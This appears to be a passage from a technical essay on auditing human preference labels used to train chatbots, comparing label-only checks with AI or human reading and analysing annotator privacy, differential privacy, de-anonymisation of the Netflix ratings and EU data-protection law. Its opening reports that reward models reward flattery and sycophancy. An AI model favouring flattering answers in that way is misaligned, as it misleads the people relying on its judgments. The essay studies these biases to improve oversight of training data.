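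Reward models have related biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), four reward models diverged from human preferences by more than 50% on vague or jargon-filled answers. On flattery, their preferences leaned the same way as people's, so a committee of such models would agree with annotators who wrongly preferred a flattering answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still finds sycophancy and overconfidence in state-of-the-art reward models. It also warns that a reward model may overrate text in the style of the language model it was built from.

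Evidence that judges favour their own writing is less settled. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) treat it as a systematic bias, but one that can also lead judges to disfavour their own writing. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the usual experiments and say that addressing it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

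Adding judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families say whether one sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open another. A standard formula converts the average correlation φ between the errors of *k* judges into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

With φ = 0.391, nine judges provide 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, and when they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time. A panel judging pairwise preferences also had about two effective votes. The Dawid–Skene model and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Label-only methods therefore have the same weakness when the annotators are machines.

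### What each family of checks finds

| Bad feedback | Labels alone | Reading the responses | Honest people at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clicking | Catch it in people with enough labels | Catches only the labels that came out wrong, about half | People torn between two good responses |
| Habit | Catch a preference for one side, miss a preference for length | Catches the wrong choices unless the judge has the same habit | Users of a page that preselects one button |
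| Lack of skill | Catch low agreement overall, often miss weakness in one subject | Catches it if the judge knows the subject better | Dissenters, and experts who know more than the judge |
| Falsification | Catch constant reversal, miss rare lies | Catches clear lies, even rare ones | Minorities who vote alike |
| Copying | Catch copied colleagues given enough overlap, often miss copied AI labels | Misses it when the copied labels are good | Skilled annotators who seldom differ |
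| Shared error | Miss it if everyone makes it | Catches it unless the judge makes it too | Crowds that are right where the judge is wrong |

Label tests mostly assess people, so they can discard all of a random clicker's labels, including the half that happened to be right. A judge that reads the responses assesses one comparison at a time and would keep that half. The distinction between the two methods is less clear for copying, because the strongest label test for copied AI answers uses labels from a second AI, which has to read the responses.

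No published study appears to have run label-only and content-reading methods on the same human comparisons and checked the results against an independent reading. The closest are the copying experiments, which replaced real annotators with simulated cheats. Huang and colleagues did not compare their label-only method with a content-reading one, and all 13 methods in *Clean First, Align Later* read at least the prompt. Both projects used HelpSteer2, but they used different releases and measured success differently.

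MultiPref would suit a direct test, because it has identifiers and four labels per comparison. Researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Have experts reread 2,000 randomly chosen comparisons without seeing the labels. They could choose either response, call a tie, reject both, or mark the choice as a matter of taste.
2. In a separate copy of the data, replace some annotators with simulated ones who commit each of the six faults at known rates.
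3. Let each method flag the same number of labels, and count how many were errors, how many errors it missed, and how many flags fell on matters of taste.
4. Train chatbots on equally large cleaned datasets, with one control group that loses comparisons at random and another that loses only split votes.

With 400 rechecked flags per method, the study could distinguish a method whose flags are right 60% of the time from one whose flags are right 50% of the time, since the difference would be nearly three standard errors. The controls in the last step matter because removing data to clean the dataset also shrinks it.

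### How little reading is enough?

Reading a few responses can resolve some ambiguities that labels alone cannot. Suppose the agreement matrix shows two large groups of annotators, but not which one judges quality and which one follows tone. A reader can look at just the comparisons on which the groups' majorities differ. If the same group is right on all 11 such comparisons and the reader is right 90% of the time, the reader will side with the wrong group on most of them only about 0.03% of the time.

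Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved a general result of this kind. In their setting, *n* raters score *n* items. A fraction α of the raters is reliable, and the others may lie and collude in any way. A manager wants to pick out the best fraction β of the items, with an average quality at most ε below that of the true best. Apart from constant factors that the theorem doesn't specify, it is enough to have

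ratings by each rater = 1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴)

ratings by the manager = log(1 / (α × β × ε)) / (β × ε²).

Neither formula contains *n*. A developer with a million annotators needs to read no more than one with a thousand.

The method first fills in the missing ratings with a low-rank fit. Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, so their rows look alike and form a block containing a fraction α of all raters. Dishonest raters can form blocks too, but at most 1/α separate blocks of that size can exist. The manager then uses their own ratings to choose which block to trust. Without those ratings, a dishonest majority could copy the honest raters' behaviour exactly but with the items shuffled, and the manager couldn't tell from the table which group was honest.

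Comparisons fit this setting if "left is better" counts as a rating of 1 and "right is better" as 0. With α and β both at one half and ε at 0.1, the formulas require about 740 readings from the manager and 160,000 ratings from each annotator. MultiPref's annotators averaged 184. Steinhardt and colleagues say the requirement for annotators is probably higher than necessary. The theorem is best taken as showing that the amount of trusted reading can stay fixed as the number of annotators grows, rather than as a procedure to apply to existing datasets.

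The proof also assumes that reliable raters err independently and broadly share the manager's ranking, and that the manager assigns items at random. If every annotator follows tone, none is reliable in this sense and the guarantee no longer holds. The manager would still notice the problem, because a crowd with 66% accuracy should match a perfect reader on about 33 of 50 random comparisons, instead of the 45 expected at 90%.

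A small number of trusted labels also helped Xu and colleagues. They corrected a judge's bias toward elaboration only if the corrected ranking matched those labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. With ten or more trusted labels, this rule allowed no harmful corrections in 6,000 trials. But it also blocked many useful ones, allowing only 34% of them with ten labels and 59% with 40.

Their other remedy was to present the same content in a terse version and an elaborate one. The two versions are equal in quality by design, so any consistent preference for one measures the bias. A developer could mix such pairs into human annotators' work. Someone has to write the pairs, but the checker can then measure the annotators' overall preference for elaboration from their labels, without reading any user's conversation.

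### A staged audit of 10,000 comparisons

In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge screened every annotator's written explanations, people reviewed the annotators with many flags, and the team removed all the work of those it confirmed as careless. An audit can follow the same plan using label tests instead of the AI judge.

Suppose 100 annotators label 10,000 comparisons, with three labels for each comparison. Each annotator gives 300 labels and also labels 20 comparisons a second time. The figures below are invented.

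From the labels alone, the developer can see that three annotators always click the same side and four reverse about half of their repeated choices. The developer can drop these seven people's 2,100 labels without reading any responses. Six others are consistent but rarely agree with their colleagues, and another five agree with each other far more often than their accuracy scores predict. These eleven could be unskilled, dishonest, or honest but with unusual tastes.

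For each of the six flagged outliers, a reader who can't see the labels reads that person's comparisons until they find 30 with a clear winner. A competent annotator might match the reader on 85% of these, and someone following an irrelevant cue on 50%. Requiring at least 21 matches would reject about 1% of competent annotators and accept about 2% of those following the cue. If two-thirds of comparisons have a clear winner, this takes 45 readings per person, or 270 in all. Reading another 45 comparisons where the group of five disagreed with everyone else should show whether its members share a mistake or a preference.

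**Reading at random.** Neither step would find an error that all the annotators share, so the reader also needs a random sample of all 10,000 comparisons, including the unanimous ones. Suppose the merged label is wrong in 5% of comparisons because of a shared error. The chance that *n* random comparisons include none of them is 0.95^n, which falls below 5% at n = 59. Larger samples serve other aims:

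| Aim, if the shared error rate is 5% | Comparisons to read |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of including at least one error | 59 |
| 95% chance of including at least five, to look for a common cause | About 180 |
| Estimate the rate to within two percentage points | About 460 |
| Detect the errors with a reader who misses 20% of them and objects to 10% of correct labels | About 500 |

The last row allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and gives an 80% chance of detection. The others assume a perfect reader. An imperfect one would object to 10% of the labels if there were no errors at all, and to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13.5% if there were 5%. The developer can recover the true rate with

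true rate = (rate of objections − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate),

which here is (13.5 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the equivalent rates for AI judges by treating human preferences as the truth. An audit of human labels can't do that, so it has to measure them on comparisons with independently established answers.

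Estimating the reader's false-alarm rate to within two percentage points, if it is 10%, takes about 860 such comparisons. Careful reading is a better use of effort. If two experts discuss each comparison and together miss only 10% of errors and object to only 2% of correct labels, about 100 random comparisons are enough.

With the less careful reader, the whole audit takes about 815 readings, or 8% of the dataset. An AI judge could read everything for little money. At the prices Li and colleagues measured, 10,000 verdicts cost about $120 from GPT-6 and 44 cents from JEV. They also tested accepting JEV's confident verdicts and sending the rest to GPT-6. On two new tasks, with thresholds set on 100 local labels for each, this combination matched GPT-6's accuracy while sending it 74% of the pairs.

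Developers shouldn't use the same shortcut to choose what people read. JEV's confidence was a poorer guide to its errors when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, and such answers can also mislead a whole group of annotators. The sample people read should therefore include comparisons on which the judge and the annotators confidently agree.

Even reading 500 random comparisons can miss a narrow error. If a shared misconception leads annotators to mislabel 0.5% of comparisons, the sample will contain two or three examples on average, and none 8% of the time. A developer worried about a particular subject, such as medicines, would have to sample it separately, which requires at least a topic tag for each prompt.

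## How much privacy does checking labels alone protect?

An auditor who rereads 815 comparisons sees whatever users typed, such as symptoms, family disputes or an employer's unannounced plans. A label-only checker receives codes in place of that text. If the codes are random, no calculation on the label matrix can recover any of the text. But the matrix still contains the annotators' choices, which can also be private.

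| Whose privacy | What the checker never receives | What the checker may still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Users who wrote the prompts | The prompts and responses | Which model they prefer, and when they use the chatbot if the records include times |
| Annotators | Their names, if the developer uses codes | Every choice they made, and whose choices resemble theirs |
| Firms with confidential text in the prompts | The text | How many comparisons came from the firm, if the codes group its staff |

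### The text stays in the training data

Training needs the prompts and responses as well as the labels, so the developer still holds the text even if the checker never sees it, and the finished model may reveal some of it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board that issues guidance on EU privacy law, warns of attacks that extract data from supposedly anonymous AI models.

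Opinions can leak in the same way. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, trained a language model on different regions' average answers to the World Values Survey, which asks about politics, religion and social norms. An attacker with access to the model's parameters was likely to identify which region a set of answers came from. The attack exposed regions rather than individuals, but checking only the labels would not prevent it.

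Since the developer already holds the text, a content-aware check may protect it as well as a label-only check does. An AI judge on the developer's own servers can read each comparison and return only a flag, so no new person or company sees a prompt. This works only if the developer doesn't send the text to an outside service or keep written explanations that quote it. The check also doesn't need annotators' identities, so they could have more privacy than under a label-only check, which has to link each person's choices.

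Label-only checks have a clearer advantage when the checker is an outside contractor, or when a firm keeps its documents and shares only its employees' labels. They can also limit how much text a developer keeps, because a developer that runs the label tests first can delete comparisons from people who fail them before anyone reads the text.

### Singling out a person by their choices

In 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed how to find a particular person's record. The attacker starts with a few films that the person has rated, perhaps learned from a conversation at work. A program gives each record points for every match, with more points for films that few people have rated. It accepts the top-scoring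 record only if that record leads the second by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores.

The program needed very little information to single out a record. With eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, and dates accurate to within two weeks, it could single out 99% of records. With two ratings and dates accurate to within three days, it could single out 68%. Without any dates, it could single out 84% from eight ratings of films outside the 500 most popular, if six of the ratings were correct.

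Narayanan and Shmatikov then compared the Netflix records with the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film website IMDb. They found strong matches for two users, although they had no independent way to confirm them. The best-matching Netflix record scored 28 standard deviations above the next best for one user and 15 for the other. One of the matched records contained ratings that suggested the person's political and religious views, which his public ratings did not reveal.

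A label matrix is harder for an attacker to use than the Netflix data in one respect, because Netflix published the film titles and a label-only checker sees only item codes. The attacker needs a key that links the codes to the actual comparisons. The developer has that key, and anyone can reconstruct it if the developer publishes the dataset with its text.

With the key, an attacker can easily single someone out. Suppose MultiPref's developers had assigned comparisons at random, and the attacker knows two that a colleague labelled. Three other people labelled the first comparison, and each has about a 1.3% chance of having labelled the second. So the two comparisons identify a single record about 96% of the time, even if the attacker doesn't know what the colleague chose. For ordinary chatbot users, one comparison is enough because nobody else labelled it.

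The rest of the record may be sensitive. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of investment advisers who rate a chatbot's recommendations. Their choices could reveal their strategies and appetite for risk.

Small changes to the data do not prevent this kind of attack. Netflix said it had altered some ratings, but when Narayanan and Shmatikov checked two acquaintances' records, they found at most 1 of 306 ratings changed in one record and 5 of 229 in the other. They argue that enough noise to stop the attack would also have made the data useless for the contest.

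### Randomising the labels

Label differential privacy limits how much anyone can infer about a person's true choice from the recorded label. The standard method is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed for surveys in 1965. Before a label leaves the annotator's device, software sometimes reverses it at random. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the rule for two options:

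P(recorded label = true choice) = e^ε / (e^ε + 1).

The privacy parameter ε sets the strength of the protection. Any recorded label is at most e^ε times as likely under one true choice as under the other. At ε = 1, that limit is about 2.7, and the software keeps the true label with probability 0.731. A person whose recorded label is A can always say the software reversed it.

This noise greatly reduces the power of agreement tests because it affects both annotators' labels. If +1 and −1 stand for the two choices, randomisation multiplies the average of each label by 2 × 0.731 − 1 = 0.462. It therefore multiplies the correlation between two annotators by 0.462² = 0.214. The number of shared comparisons needed to detect a weak correlation is proportional to the inverse square of that correlation, so it rises by a factor of 1 / 0.214², or about 22.

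| ε for each label | True labels kept | Correlation that remains | Shared comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 6% | 278 times as many |
| 1 | 73% | 21% | 22 times as many |
| 2 | 88% | 58% | 3 times as many |
| 3 | 95% | 82% | 1.5 times as many |

Two independent annotators with an accuracy of 0.8 normally agree on 68% of comparisons, and about 123 shared comparisons are enough to put that rate four standard errors above chance. At ε = 1, their recorded labels agree only 53.8% of the time, and the same test takes about 2,700 shared comparisons, or about 22 times as many. If annotators can also declare a tie, the software has to spread its changes over more options, and the test takes about 57 times as many comparisons as it would without the changes.

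Other tests are also weaker. Two annotators who give identical labels appear to agree 61% of the time, which hides the most obvious sign of copying. An annotator who never contradicts themselves appears to produce cycles in 20% of triads, compared with 25% for a random clicker. Tests that use each label separately, such as the test for a position habit, need only about 4.7 times as many labels.

The low-rank pattern remains because randomisation shrinks every annotator's skill number by the same factor. A checker who knows ε can correct the estimates by dividing by that factor, but this magnifies their random error, so it does not reduce the number of comparisons needed.

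Training tolerates the noise better than agreement tests do. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis of a simple reward model, randomising labels at ε = 1 multiplies the bound on the error by 2.16 when each person gives one label. Offsetting that increase takes 4.7 times as many labels, compared with 22 times as many for an agreement test. A developer could therefore choose a noise level that still allows useful training but leaves too little agreement to check the annotators.

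Some good results for randomised response come from settings that offer little protection. Qi and colleagues compared it with two other methods on survey questions, and it gave the lowest prediction error at most values of ε. The error fell quickly as ε rose towards 10, then levelled off near the error from training without privacy. But at ε = 9, the method would on average change fewer than one of the 1,500 training labels.

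### Protecting a whole record

The guarantee also weakens as a person gives more labels. Suppose an annotator favours the same political side in 20 comparisons, and an attacker knows which 20. At ε = 1 for each label, the majority of the recorded labels would reveal the annotator's side more than 98% of the time. Randomising the labels also doesn't hide which comparisons someone labelled, and an attacker needs only that information to find the person's record.

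To protect all *m* of a person's labels together, randomised response has to use ε / m for each one. With MultiPref's average of 184 labels per annotator and a total ε of 1, the software would keep each true label with probability 0.501. An agreement test would then need about 18 billion times as many shared comparisons as it would without randomised response.

Zhang and colleagues propose a better training method, which averages each person's influence on the reward model, discards outliers and adds noise at every training step. In their analysis, the error falls as people contribute more labels, whereas with randomised response it rises. In tests on summaries and on writing with a chosen sentiment, the method also beat other ways of protecting whole records. But it limits what the finished model reveals, so it gives annotators no protection from a checker who receives the original labels.

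Zhang and colleagues assume that the prompts are already public. This may hold for hired annotators who work from a published set of prompts, but not for users who write about their own lives. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that much recent research makes the same assumption. It instead protects the prompt, responses and label together.

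### Releasing totals instead of labels

A developer can also run the calculations itself and give the checker only the totals. Tests on individuals need only how often each person chose the left-hand response, reversed a repeated choice or produced a cycle. If all users have the same chance of preferring the stronger model when fully attentive, Cai and Li's method needs only how many comparisons each user made and how often they chose the stronger model. An attacker can't match such totals to particular prompts.

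Tests on pairs of annotators need the agreement matrix, which is enough for a low-rank fit but not for the full Dawid–Skene model. A matrix based on few shared comparisons can reveal individual labels. If two annotators agree on all or none of their shared comparisons, anyone who knows one person's choices can work out the other's. Such cases would be common in MultiPref, where an average pair shares two or three comparisons. Two people who agree 65% of the time would agree on both or neither of two shared comparisons 55% of the time.

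The EDPB gives a similar example about a staff survey. A manager sees only how many people gave each score. But if everyone took part and nobody scored the company culture above 3 out of 5, the manager knows that every team member is critical of it.

Successive releases can reveal even more. Suppose a developer publishes the agreement counts, adds one comparison labeled by four people, and publishes the counts again. Subtracting the old counts from the new ones shows which of the four people agreed with each other, so someone who knows one of the four labels can work out the other three.

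To reduce these risks, a developer can leave out pairs of annotators who share few comparisons, or add noise to the counts. *SquareχPO* (2025) distinguishes the local model of privacy, in which people's labels are randomised before collection, from the central model, in which a trusted holder keeps the original data and protects the output. Agreement tests lose much less accuracy under the central model.

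In MultiPref, changing one label changes the agreement counts of three annotator pairs by at most one each, so adding Laplace noise with a scale of 3 to each count protects that label at ε = 1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 4. For a pair with 100 shared comparisons, chance alone gives the count a standard deviation of about 5. With the noise, about 150 shared comparisons are as informative as 100 without it, whereas randomised response would require about 2,200.

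But the same noise would overwhelm the counts for an average MultiPref pair. Protecting an annotator's whole record would require about 184 times as much noise, which would overwhelm the larger counts too.

Encryption can remove the need to trust a single holder of the labels. Two servers can each store a random-looking share of every label and compute the matrix together without either seeing the labels. The matrix still reveals as much as one computed from unencrypted labels. It can also expose groups with similar opinions, so someone who learns one member's politics may be able to guess the rest of the group's.

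### Deleting identifiers

Deleting annotator identifiers would prevent a checker from linking a person's choices together, but the checker would also be unable to test individual annotators or compute reliability scores for them, as Huang and colleagues did for MultiPref.

Changing people's codes regularly is a compromise. If the stronger model deserves to win 70% of the time, Cai and Li's test needs about 100 labels to separate attentive users from random clickers, so a developer could give users a new code after every 100 labels. This would weaken agreement tests more, because if every annotator's labels are split at random between two codes, each pair of codes shares only a quarter as many comparisons as the two annotators did.

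A developer could instead score the annotators, attach each person's score to their labels, and then delete the identifiers. It should round the scores into a few broad bands, because a precise score such as 0.6463 would link one person's labels to each other. After deleting the identifiers, the developer can't run a new test on old records or remove the work of someone it later finds to be dishonest.

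### Coded labels under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, and replacing a name with a code doesn't necessarily make a record anonymous. In January 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) took the view that coded data remain personal if someone could use additional information to attribute them to a person, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025).

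In September 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data may not be personal for a recipient that can't identify the people behind it. An EU agency had collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court also held that personal opinions are closely linked to their authors, and that the agency's duty to tell people about the transfer depended on whether the agency itself could identify them.

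Under the EDPB's 2026 draft, an outside firm that checks labels on a developer's instructions must treat them as personal data if the developer can identify the annotators, even if the firm can't. An independent researcher who sets their own aims can instead consider whether they themselves could identify the annotators. A contract that forbids the researcher to identify anyone is not enough by itself to rule this out, because the EDPB does not treat it as equivalent to a legal prohibition.

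The draft sets three tests for anonymity: nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something meaningful about a particular person. Most label-only checks need longer records, which are more likely to fail the first test. Data that fail one test need further analysis but are not necessarily personal. Survey opinions without demographic details, for example, may pass the linkage test. But under the draft, data clearly used to evaluate a specific individual or treat them in a particular way are not anonymous. Data used to decide whose labels to discard appear to fit that description.

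The GDPR may change. In October 2026, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position for amendments that the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as simplifying data protection rules. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for coded data. They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.
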